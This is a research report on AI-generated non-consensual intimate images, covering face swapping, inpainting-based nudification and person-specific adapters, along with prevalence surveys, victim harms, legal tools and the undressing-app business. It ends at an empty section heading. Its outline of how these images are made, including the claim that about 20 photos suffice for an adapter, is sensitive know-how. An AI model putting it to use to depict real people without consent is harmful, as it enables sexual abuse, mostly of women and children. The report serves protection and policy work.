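# Protecting real people from AI-generated images made without their consent

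## How AI models come to depict real people, and where protection can act

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of pictures to produce new ones. Many can start from a photograph of a real person and show that person in a scene that never happened. The results include advertisements, jokes and abuse. The abuse is mostly sexual and mostly targets women and girls. A *synthetic intimate image* is a realistic nude or sexual image, video or recording of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. A person is identifiable if a viewer could recognise them from the face, the body, a mark such as a tattoo, or details that accompany the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate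 images of them without their consent. Good figures are scarce. Most evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and victims may prefer to keep quiet.

Sexual fakes are much older than AI. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces them from caricatures through darkroom composites to Photoshop. Making a convincing fake took time and skill, and the usual alternative was to get hold of a real intimate picture that a partner had shared in confidence or the abuser had filmed in secret. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes this need for access as the barrier until recently. Abusers now need only an ordinary photograph from a social media page, so they can target people who have never posed for an intimate picture.

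### Competing names

Researchers have not agreed on what to call these images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list about ten terms and abbreviations in current use, some of which differ in meaning. "Synthetic" could include skilled Photoshop edits, while "AI-generated" refers only to images made with AI. "Explicit" is narrower than "intimate", so a count of "explicit" images may leave out a picture of someone in a see-through dress that a count of "intimate" images includes. This is one reason to be careful when comparing prevalence figures between studies.

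Many researchers and activists avoid the popular phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Professionals stopped using "child pornography" for the same reason. "Revenge porn" drew similar criticism, and many scholars now say "image-based sexual abuse", which covers both real and fabricated pictures. The legal scholar Mary Anne Franks still uses "pornography", to stress the prurient character of the material. "Deepfake" on its own is too broad, since it also describes a faked speech by a politician.

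### Three technical routes

Face swapping came first, and the word "deepfake" goes back to a Reddit account of 2017. *FakeTracer* (2023) explains the original method. It needs two sets of face pictures, one of the target and one of the performer whose face will be replaced. During training, a shared encoder learns to compress any face into a short numerical description, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from it. To make the swap, the user runs the performer's face through the encoder and rebuilds it with the target's decoder. The target's face then appears in the film with the performer's expression and head tilt. Sexual fakes of this kind put the target's face on the body of someone in an existing pornographic film.

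In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) gave 39 volunteers about three hours of footage of one man and two hours to make a video of him speaking a set sentence. Nine succeeded with tools they found themselves. When 29 of the volunteers came back and received suitable tools and tutorials, 17 succeeded. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since they were trying for a second time, but finding the right software was clearly part of the difficulty. Human examiners recognised all the results as fake. The task also required a cloned voice, which a silent sexual clip does not, so the study probably overstates how hard such a clip was to make. Easier methods already existed. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) describes techniques that swap any two faces without retraining, and consumer apps for people with no technical knowledge.

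Whereas face swapping replaces the face, inpainting keeps it and redraws another part of the picture. It takes three inputs: a photograph, a mask that marks the region to replace, and a short text that describes what should go there (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026, *BODYBENCH*). The model fills the marked region so that it fits the rest. It is usually a diffusion model, which has learned to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by text. Nudification, the altering of a photograph so that a clothed person appears undressed, is often inpainting with the mask over the body. It needs only one photograph. The model has no information about what is under the clothes, so it generates a plausible body, which looks believable because the face and room around it are real. Qiwei and colleagues also point out that defences built against face swapping do not work against inpainting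 of the body, because they protect the face, which this kind of edit leaves unchanged.

The remaining route is to adapt a model to one person. A text-to-image model generates pictures from a written description, but it ordinarily contains no information about a private individual. Further training on a small set of photographs produces a person-specific adapter, a small add-on file that makes the model reproduce that person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can suffice. Inpainting needs less input but yields a single picture, whereas anyone with a copy of the adapter can generate any number of pictures of the person, in any setting. Such adapters are common for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on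 its developer's servers, and every request has to pass through them.

As making these images came to require less skill, the range of people targeted widened. In the face-swap years, a small number of capable producers made most of the material and mainly targeted famous women. Today's undressing services require only an uploaded photograph and a click. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 synthetic intimate images and videos from an anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026 and classed 55.8% of them as showing people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the increase may come from the difference in sites, since MrDeepFakes, the best-known earlier site, allowed only celebrities as targets and the forum has no such rule. The software used to identify celebrities was also right only 88% of the time on a test set. Still,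 the researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the people in the non-celebrity group were obscure. About a third of the items were videos, mostly five to eight seconds long, which current models can produce from a single still image.

### The older chain and the wider map

Until recently, whoever wanted such an image of a particular person had to go through four steps, which Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, lay out. They had to obtain a tool, obtain a photograph of the target and upload it, generate the image in private, and then distribute it somewhere else. Every step cost some effort, and between the third and the fourth lay a gap in which the picture existed but nobody else had seen it. (Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, folds all four into one public exchange.)

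The makers of generated images can also be harder to identify. A secretly filmed video may show a shared flat or the abuser's tattoo, while a generated one may contain no clue to who made it. Wyss and colleagues argue that when public photographs are enough to make such images, almost anyone could be a suspect. The useful traces are on the maker's devices and the servers of the service that generated the image, and investigators generally need a suspect before they can search either. This reasoning seems sound, though it is based on constructed scenarios, not police statistics.

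The four steps describe what the abuser does but leave out the companies whose products make each step possible. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map these products, and identified 11 categories of technology in five roles: creation, distribution, proliferation and discovery, infrastructural support, and monetization. They criticize existing efforts for each targeting a single site or model, which another soon replaces. This report regroups the 11 categories below by where a protective measure could act, with one addition at the end.

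| Point of protection | Categories in the map | What someone can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training datasets | Leave nudity out of what the model learns from |
| Model | Generative AI models | Apply concept erasure: change the parameters so that the model no longer produces a chosen subject, such as nudity or one person's face |
| Interface | Generative AI interfaces (apps, websites, chatbots) | Refuse requests that depict real people; run an identity filter that recognises a named or pictured person |
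| Hosting | Distribution channels, developer platforms, critical service providers | Delete images and adapters; find copies by hash matching, which compares short codes computed from images; withdraw servers |
| Discovery | Search engines, advertisement platforms, app stores, deepfake creation communities | Delist, reject or close |
| Payment | Payment processors | Refuse to handle the money |
| The photograph itself | None | Add a protective perturbation, a nearly invisible change meant to make later AI edits fail |

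Measures near the top of the table protect everybody, including people who will never learn that they were at risk. A model's training data limits what it can generate. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on women. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering sexual content from training data as an emerging and effective way to raise the barrier. However, Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate sexual images of children after such filtering. Filters at the interface depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Hawkins and colleagues note that these filters make abuse harder with closed models but do little once a user runs an open-weight model at home.

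Further down the table, the companies that can act may never have thought of themselves as involved. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it shut in May 2025 because, according to a notice on the site, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. That same year, 47 state attorneys general asked the large search and payment companies to stop leading people to undressing tools and stop processing the sellers' fees. The photograph is the only point in the table that the depicted person controls, and she has to act before she posts it.

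The map shows which technologies are involved, but not how much each contributes or how losing one would affect the others. Ding and colleagues identify those questions as future work. Outsiders do not know which models most undressing apps run on, because the apps do not disclose it.

### The legal tools

Most of these measures are voluntary unless a law requires them. The available laws differ mainly in who has to act, and against whom.

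If the legislature has made it a *crime* to make, publish or threaten to publish an image, the state can punish a person who does so. The prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). A *civil claim* lets the depicted person sue for money or a court order. Prosecutions and civil claims both need a known defendant, but the person responsible for a synthetic image is often unknown.

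*Notice and removal* avoids the difficulty by requiring the platform to take content down after a valid request, whoever made the content. The US version gives platforms 48 hours, and the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces it. A *product ban* acts earlier, by forbidding the tool itself. Minnesota's law of May 2026 prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify images with it. Such laws are rare. Of 63 state laws reviewed by Ding and colleagues, all of which predate Minnesota's, only five addressed technology companies at all.

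Some American states also treat a person's likeness, meaning the features others recognise them by, somewhat like property. The *right of publicity* gives people control over certain uses, mostly commercial, of their name and likeness. Recent statutes extend the idea to the *digital replica*, a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's likeness or voice.

*Section 230*, by contrast, is a US statute of 1996 that shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. It does not protect a service that helped to create the content, and many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a case about a flat-sharing website. The site was immune for what users typed into an open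 text box, but not for a search system designed to sort listings by sex and by the presence of children. An AI image generator is hard to classify under this test because the user supplies the photograph and the request, but the company's model draws the body. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear, and in some cases unlikely, that the statute covered AI output. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises an article by the lawyer Graham Ryan, who predicts that courts will refuse immunity where the AI materially contributes to the content.

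### Three example images

The sections on law apply each statute to the same three hypothetical pictures. All three show one woman, an adult with no public career. Someone made them from an ordinary photograph on her social media page without asking her, and anyone who knows her would recognise her in each.

The *fabricated nude* shows her naked. The *bikini edit* keeps the original pose and background but replaces her clothes with a revealing bikini. The *humiliating scene* shows her fully dressed, drunk, and vomiting in a gutter, with nothing sexual in the image.

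The nude is the picture most people imagine when they hear of this kind of abuse. The bikini edit is included because so much of the actual demand resembles it. In the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied, requests to make a picture more revealing were more common than requests to remove clothing or add nudity. The gutter picture represents harm with no sexual element, such as the faked scenes of drug use that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists under defamation. A person can lose a job over such a picture as surely as over a nude.

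## What victims of fabricated intimate images report

Researchers know far more about victims of real intimate images than about victims of fabricated ones. Several surveys estimate how many people have been victims of fabricated images, but they measure different things. Most figures on harm come from studies that combine real and fabricated images or that predate today's image generators. Interviews specifically about AI images have so far involved small groups.

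### How many people

The 2.2% cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which reports a ten-country survey from May and June 2023. The figure is broader than the safety report's wording suggests, because it includes anyone who said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, shared one or threatened to share one. Only 1.2% said that someone had made one.

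In another way, the figure is too narrow. The researchers first asked respondents whether anyone had digitally altered a picture of them, since they turned 18, to make it nude or sexual. They then asked those who said yes whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The figure therefore leaves out still pictures and everyone who answered "don't know". The definition that respondents had read also described swapping faces into pornographic films but did not mention undressing someone in a photograph. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 8.0% of respondents in the same survey said yes to the first question. That number includes ordinary photo editing, some of it perhaps decades old. So the share of adults who knew in 2023 of an AI-made intimate picture of themselves was probably between 1.2% and 8.0%.

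Both the low and high estimates leave out people who never found out. Someone who makes a fake for private use, or trades it in a closed group, has no reason to tell the woman in it. But when only one respondent in a hundred says yes, a few careless or joking answers can noticeably inflate the result, even after the polling company has removed bots and people who rushed.

The newest national figures come from *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 conducted in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said someone had ever shared sexual images of them online or by phone without consent, and 26.0% of that group, or about 1.7% of all respondents, said AI was involved. The 26.0% is based on only about 120 people, so its margin of error runs from 17% to 35%. The question about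 AI covered "any AI", including voice changing and chatbots, so some of these cases may involve authentic pictures. On the other hand, the figures exclude images that were made but never shared, and the researchers counted "I don't know" as a no.

UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) gives a much larger number, estimating that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled the results up to the population. In some countries the rate reached 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of that size. Asking about the past year relies less on memory than asking whether it has ever happened. But these were household surveys, and children may well keep quiet if a parent is in the next room. UNICEF's statement also omits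 the question's wording, so it is hard to know how the children understood it.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a finding by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, that one in ten minors it asked knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This figure doesn't show what share of children are victims, because a whole school year may know about one incident and some of what children report is rumour.

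Helpline reports are a better guide to the trend than to the total. Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved pictures that the children believed to be fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. That is about double the 2025 rate, though some of the rise may reflect greater awareness of the service.

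### Targets and makers

Surveys and collections of online material differ on whether the victims are mostly men or women. In the 2023 survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Umbach and colleagues also cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are sexualised images of actresses and female musicians. The figures differ partly because the survey counts people and the estimate counts videos. One famous woman can appear in thousands of videos, and she is unlikely to be on a survey panel. The researchers also suggest that men are more often targets of sexual extortion, in which the picture may never appear online. Women may be less likely to find out, since men share such pictures among themselves. None of this has been tested, and the survey is weak evidence that men are the main victims.

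The Australian study needs similar care. Among teenagers whose sexual images someone had shared, 37.5% of the boys and 19.7% of the girls said that AI was involved, and Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation disproportionately targeted boys. For images, that goes too far. More girls than boys had images shared in the first place, so the figures work out at roughly 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls, a difference of a handful of people. (The gap is larger for sexual approaches by adults, where AI might mean a disguised voice or face.)

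Most data on the relationship between victim and perpetrator cover image abuse of all kinds, not just fabricated images. Umbach and colleagues (2025) found that almost half of the perpetrators of such abuse were current or former partners, and that people under 35 were about twice as likely as older people to report it. Fabricated images may well follow a different pattern, because the maker no longer needs to have been close to the victim. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes cases in which students made such images of their teachers. One teacher found sexual deepfakes of herself on the phone of a student who had secretly photographed under other teachers' skirts. Another student set up a fake account in a teacher's name and posted fabricated sexual images there, using her family's wedding photographs.

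Makers' accounts of their motives come largely from one Australian project. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Asher Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims over Zoom in June 2024. NZCity reported that the motives included money, curiosity, revenge and encouragement from peers. Some young men made and shared the images to bond with friends or gain status, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025). Many agreed that deepfake abuse is harmful in general but did not apply this to their own actions, and blamed the victim or the technology.

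Ten volunteers can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. The range of motives still matters for protection. Removing posts deprives a man who wants status of the audience he needs, but a man who is merely curious can look at the picture alone, so only stopping him from making it will have any effect.

Tolerance of sexual deepfakes extends beyond offenders. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, conducted for the police. About a quarter either saw nothing legally or morally wrong with creating, viewing, sharing or selling a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented, or felt neutral about it. The share who saw nothing wrong is smaller, since that figure includes the neutral responses. Those who found it acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch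 pornography and to hold views that the researchers classed as aligned with misogyny.

### The harm from authentic and fabricated images

Clare McGlynn and colleagues spoke to 75 victims for *It's torture for the soul* (2021), the best-known interview study of image abuse. They use "social rupture" to mean a sharp break in a victim's life that affects her sense of herself and her relationships with other people. The interviews took place before generative image tools became widely available, so they are mainly evidence about older forms of abuse.

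The survey evidence has the same limitation, because it covers secret filming, theft, threats and sharing as well as altered pictures. When Umbach and colleagues asked victims about their most significant experience, 61.4% reported at least one harm. Damage to mental health was the most common, at 33.4%, and women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report it. Victims also described mistrust of new partners, heavier drinking and fear that others would find out. Wyss and colleagues cite earlier, equally broad research showing that victims struggle to concentrate at work or in their studies.

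Of 274 written answers from people who ticked "other" when asked about harms, 74% described no impact, often because the image had never circulated. The survey did not include a "no impact" option, which partly explains why so many of these answers appeared under "other".

The evidence on fabricated images specifically is thinner. The 15 victims in the Australian interviews often played down what had happened to them, which Culture Reframed's summary of *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* describes as a way of coping. If other victims do the same, some of them will appear unharmed in questionnaires. Children who contact Childline, a British helpline, are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery* (2026). A teacher targeted as in the Korean cases has to keep facing classes in which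 any pupil may have seen the pictures. Nobody appears to have measured how many victims of AI images leave a job or a school. The claim that such images drive women out of public debate also rests more on scholars' arguments than on counts.

Extortion is the harm that AI most clearly changes. The older method required the victim to send an intimate picture first, usually after days of flattery by a stranger. An extortionist with a fabricated picture can skip this step, so following the usual advice never to send such pictures is no longer enough to prevent extortion. Thorn and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children examined reports of financial sexual extortion of children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that the threat involved fabricated images in 11% of the cases with identifiable tactics. Among the adults surveyed in 2023, 1.2% said someone had threatened to share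 a deepfake of them.

### Does a fake harm less?

There is a serious case that fabricated intimate images wrong their victims less than authentic ones do. An authentic picture reveals the victim's actual body and usually involves a second wrong, such as a hidden camera or a broken confidence. The victim of a fake can truthfully say that it is not her. The philosopher Carl Öhman argues that making a deepfake for oneself is plainly wrong once one considers the inequality between men and women in which it takes place. Without that context, he finds it harder to explain the wrong, because the practice is in some ways comparable to a private sexual fantasy, which few people think immoral.

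The public seems to consider abuse involving authentic images somewhat worse than abuse involving deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents to rate acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). Sharing authentic images scored 0.27 higher than sharing deepfakes of ordinary people, and secret filming scored 0.56 higher than making a deepfake. Sharing a deepfake scored 0.68 higher than viewing one, so whether the picture circulated mattered more to these respondents than whether it was real. They also strongly disagreed that people shouldn't get upset about a fake of themselves, with average agreement below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 in every country.

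Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, surveyed 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making them and opposed sharing even more, especially if the content was sexual. Some found it more acceptable to seek such material out. In a survey in England and Wales, 92% of respondents called sexual deepfakes harmful, but most thought other crimes, such as phone theft, did more harm. Desroches and colleagues warn that victims who expect this reaction may hesitate to go to the police.

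These are all opinions about harm, mostly from people who have not suffered it. Denying the picture is also enough only if a victim's trouble comes from people believing it. Respondents in an earlier American study considered sexual deepfakes highly harmful even when they were labelled as fake. A label does not remove the humiliation of knowing that colleagues have looked, and a victim may have no chance to explain herself to an employer who rejects her without mentioning the picture.

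Research still lacks a direct comparison between victims of authentic and fabricated images. Researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions and match them on how far the picture spread, who made it and how the victim found out. In October 2026, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues noted in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that little research had examined whether deepfake abuse produces distinct harms. Existing data may offer a start, because the ten-country survey recorded which acts each victim's most significant experience involved. To study attitudes, researchers could give people the same story with only the word "real" or "fake" changed. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) already used this kind of experiment with 1,925 adults to test how a victim's gender and race affect people's judgments.

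Until someone does this work, it remains unproven whether fabricated intimate images are just as harmful as real ones or less harmful. The claim that they are harmless is much weaker, since it conflicts with nearly everything victims and the public have told researchers.

### Finding the maker

In the 2023 survey, 30.9% of victims of image abuse of any kind had neither reported it nor told anyone. Those who did act, including by asking platforms to remove the images, more often found each step unhelpful than helpful. Among the Australian teenagers who told someone about online sexual abuse, more had told an AI chatbot (18.7%) than an authority such as a teacher or the police (13.2%).

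When a victim does go to the police, AI makes it harder to find suspects. Wyss and colleagues worked through four invented scenarios, each with and without generative AI, and found that AI mostly removes evidence that helps to find suspects, while adding some that helps to test whether a given suspect did it.

Fabricated images can leave police with fewer clues. In traditional extortion, the offender chats with the victim for some time, often on a dating site and then on a messaging service. The offender may let something slip in any of these conversations, and police can compare the registration details each company holds. An offender with a fabricated picture may send only the threat. AI changes voyeurism even more. A man who hides a camera in a changing room has to go there, and may leave fingerprints or appear on security footage, whereas software lets him undress someone in a holiday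 photograph from another country. AI makes little difference to cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted sexual pictures, because the best clues come from how the picture was sent.

If the suspect is a vengeful former partner, investigators can still ask the platform about the account that posted the picture. The timing of the post might point to him, but it would not be proof. If investigators have other grounds to search his phone, they may find the original photographs, the software and a copy of the fabricated image.

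Victims can sometimes help identify who made the images. Wyss and colleagues argue that technically almost anyone could be the maker, which is probably too pessimistic for some real cases. In the Korean cases, the makers were pupils at the victims' own schools, and a victim who suspects someone she sees every day can give the police a place to start. The source photograph can also narrow the list of suspects if, for example, she had shared it with only thirty people.

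An online undressing service may have the uploaded photograph, the customer's internet address and a payment record, none of which a hidden camera would have produced. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such records with anyone else.

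## Websites and apps built to undress people in photographs

People who cannot run an image model on their own computer can pay a website to undress someone in a photograph. Two studies from 2025 examine these services as businesses.

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) went through 20 websites in July 2024 as a new customer would. They collected names from campaign groups and from articles ranking the best undressing apps until they found no new ones. They did not upload anyone's photograph or buy anything, so they could report only what the sites advertised. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, analysed 29 apps for *There Are No Limits!* (2025). According to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025), she began with 101 candidates and dropped those that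 were defunct, duplicates, in Russian or apparently meant for something else. For legal and ethical reasons she also dropped apps that set no minimum age, so her sample probably leaves out some of the least scrupulous sellers.

### What they sell

Nineteen of the 20 websites specialised in undressing women. All of Williams's apps could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could do so for men, and the others gave men female anatomy. Nine of the 20 websites also offered to show the person in a sexual act. Five offered to change the person's clothes, for instance to lingerie or a bikini, the kind of edit shown in this report's second example image. Half of the websites mentioned somewhere that the customer needed the depicted person's consent, but none checked.

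An image cost 31 cents on average on the cheapest paid plans, and 6 cents at the lowest. Of the 29 apps Williams examined, 26 had a free trial or free tier. Eight of the websites offered a free nude, but blurred it or put a large watermark over it until the customer paid.

Customers do much of the advertising. About two thirds of the apps Williams studied gave credits or discounts for bringing in new users, and eight of the 20 websites paid selected promoters a share of the revenue they brought in, between 25% and 50% where the rate was public. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes a site that claims to have paid promoters more than $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%. If that is true, the promoters brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

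In *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues studied the promotion of undressing services on six Reddit forums over five months of 2025. Two thirds of the users who mentioned a service also posted a referral link, but the average promoter posted one only 2.4 times, so banning the busiest accounts would achieve little. In October the most-mentioned service changed its terms to let it end rewards and cancel credits. Mentions of it dropped sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits.

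Five of the 20 websites also sold other businesses access to their models for $20 to $299. Buyers can put their own brand on the results, so they can start a new site without having their own model.

These companies may hold evidence against their customers, though perhaps only briefly. All but one of the apps Williams studied had a privacy policy, typically with an assurance that the service deletes images after download or keeps them only for a limited time. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Gibson and colleagues were able to open accounts on 17 websites but could delete their account on only one.

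### Traffic and revenue

Traffic estimates depend heavily on what researchers count as an undressing service. The figures below come from ISD's 2026 report; ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*; The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*; and *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

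| Period | Services counted | Monthly traffic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 | 24 million visitors | Graphika, a research company, cited by ISD |
| January to June 2024 | 16 | About 33 million visits | The Decoder |
| May 2025 | 31 | 20.7 million visits | ISD |
| October 2025 | 10 | More than 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million visitors | ISD |

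These rows do not show a trend. Some count visits and others count visitors, and a person who tries three sites may count as three visitors. ISD's 181 sites include face-swapping and general editing tools that lack safeguards. Its ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months, about five times the monthly traffic of Indicator's ten. ISD's broader definition probably explains more of that gap than growth does. Indicator's own comparison over time is more useful for judging growth, and it shows that visits to its ten sites rose by 4% in six months. All these figures predate the European Union's ban on AI systems that undress people.

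Revenue is even less certain. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the 85 sites they reviewed earned up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues later cited this as "over" $36 million, although that figure was the estimate's upper limit. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, put the revenue of phone apps that could undress women at $117 million. But people had downloaded those apps 705 million times, so many customers were presumably paying for other features.

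### Suppliers and owners

The services rely on a small number of well-known companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites they studied, and that customers could sign in to 53 with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample, Cloudflare served 58% of the sites. ISD found no sign that the infrastructure companies knew what they were supporting.

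Payment is harder to trace. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, including five that accepted nothing else. Eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. ISD found the names of ordinary payment firms on dozens of sites but did not check whether those payment options worked. Looking more closely at 28 sites, it found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, even though the checkout looked like a normal Visa one. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

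Among the same 28 sites, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains, each apparently run by a single operator. It could identify only 14 companies in its whole sample, and none was both registered in a single country and open about who owned it. One of the busiest services was registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service were governed by Estonian law.

### Lawsuits

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). City officials called the lawsuit the first of its kind. The defendants were in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia. Chiu accused them of breaking state and federal laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography. He also sued under California's unfair competition law, which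 allows a city attorney to sue a business for practices that other laws forbid.

Briver LLC, one of the defendants in San Francisco's lawsuit, agreed in June 2025 to pay $100,000 and never again run a site that makes such images, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By February 2026, the case covered 22 services. According to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, the city had served papers on eight defendants, settled with two and expected default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. Eleven sites were offline in California, though some may still have been available elsewhere. Settlements and default judgments leave the legal theory largely untested. Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the litigation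 might bring free-speech challenges under the First Amendment (*San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025).

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI apps. The company had kept placing ads after Meta repeatedly removed them for breaking its rules. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* says its reporting contributed to Meta's decision to sue. Meta said it sued to stop CrushAI from advertising on its platforms, so even a complete victory would not shut down the apps.

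In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of ClothOff, with help from a Yale Law School clinic. She alleges that a classmate used the service on photographs taken when she was 14, and her lawyers argue that this makes the resulting images child sexual abuse material. She wants the court to make the company delete the images and stop operating. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe its owners are in Belarus. In January 2026 they were still trying to serve it with the lawsuit. ClothOff's main site had 1.98 million visits in the month she sued, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. That month is too early to measure any effect of the lawsuit, but years of bad publicity had not driven customers away.

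Prosecutors can sometimes act against a site without finding its owner. In September 2026, a court order allowed New York prosecutors to take over the web addresses of 12 sites selling deepfakes, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

### App stores, advertising and search

The app stores have removed many undressing apps, and sellers have responded by disguising them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and the companies deleted most of them. In April it found both stores running ads for undressing apps in their search results, 404 Media reported. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors, and Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven.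 ISD's searches for obvious terms turned up apps in March but none in June.

Yet in July San Francisco demanded that Apple remove eight more apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). In November WIRED revealed a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains, many posing as everyday tools such as language tutors or workout coaches. As Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises, a newly installed app contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the innocent version or the sexual one. Arriving through a related ad on Facebook or Instagram seemed to be one trigger for the sexual version, so a reviewer who downloaded the app directly from the store might have seen nothing wrong. Apple removed 19 of the apps. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025.

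When Meta announced the CrushAI suit, it promised new technology to detect these ads. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Mantzarlis (2026) still counted at least 11,336 ads for undressing websites between February and early September 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but by then they had reached millions of users. More than half of the ads promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project argues that Meta could block such ads in advance but does not want to lose the revenue. Meta blames criminals who keep changing their methods. The previously reported domains and publishers count against this explanation, because Meta does not need new technology to recognise a domain that someone has already reported.

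Even so, blocking ads might not reduce traffic much. Display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites ISD studied, and social media brought 3.6%. Another 52.5% of visits were direct, though some of those visitors may have first seen an ad. Search engines brought 25%. ISD found links to undressing tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo, months after the state attorneys general had asked all three to act. Six leading chatbots, including Google's and Microsoft's, refused to list such tools.

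### Whether closures last

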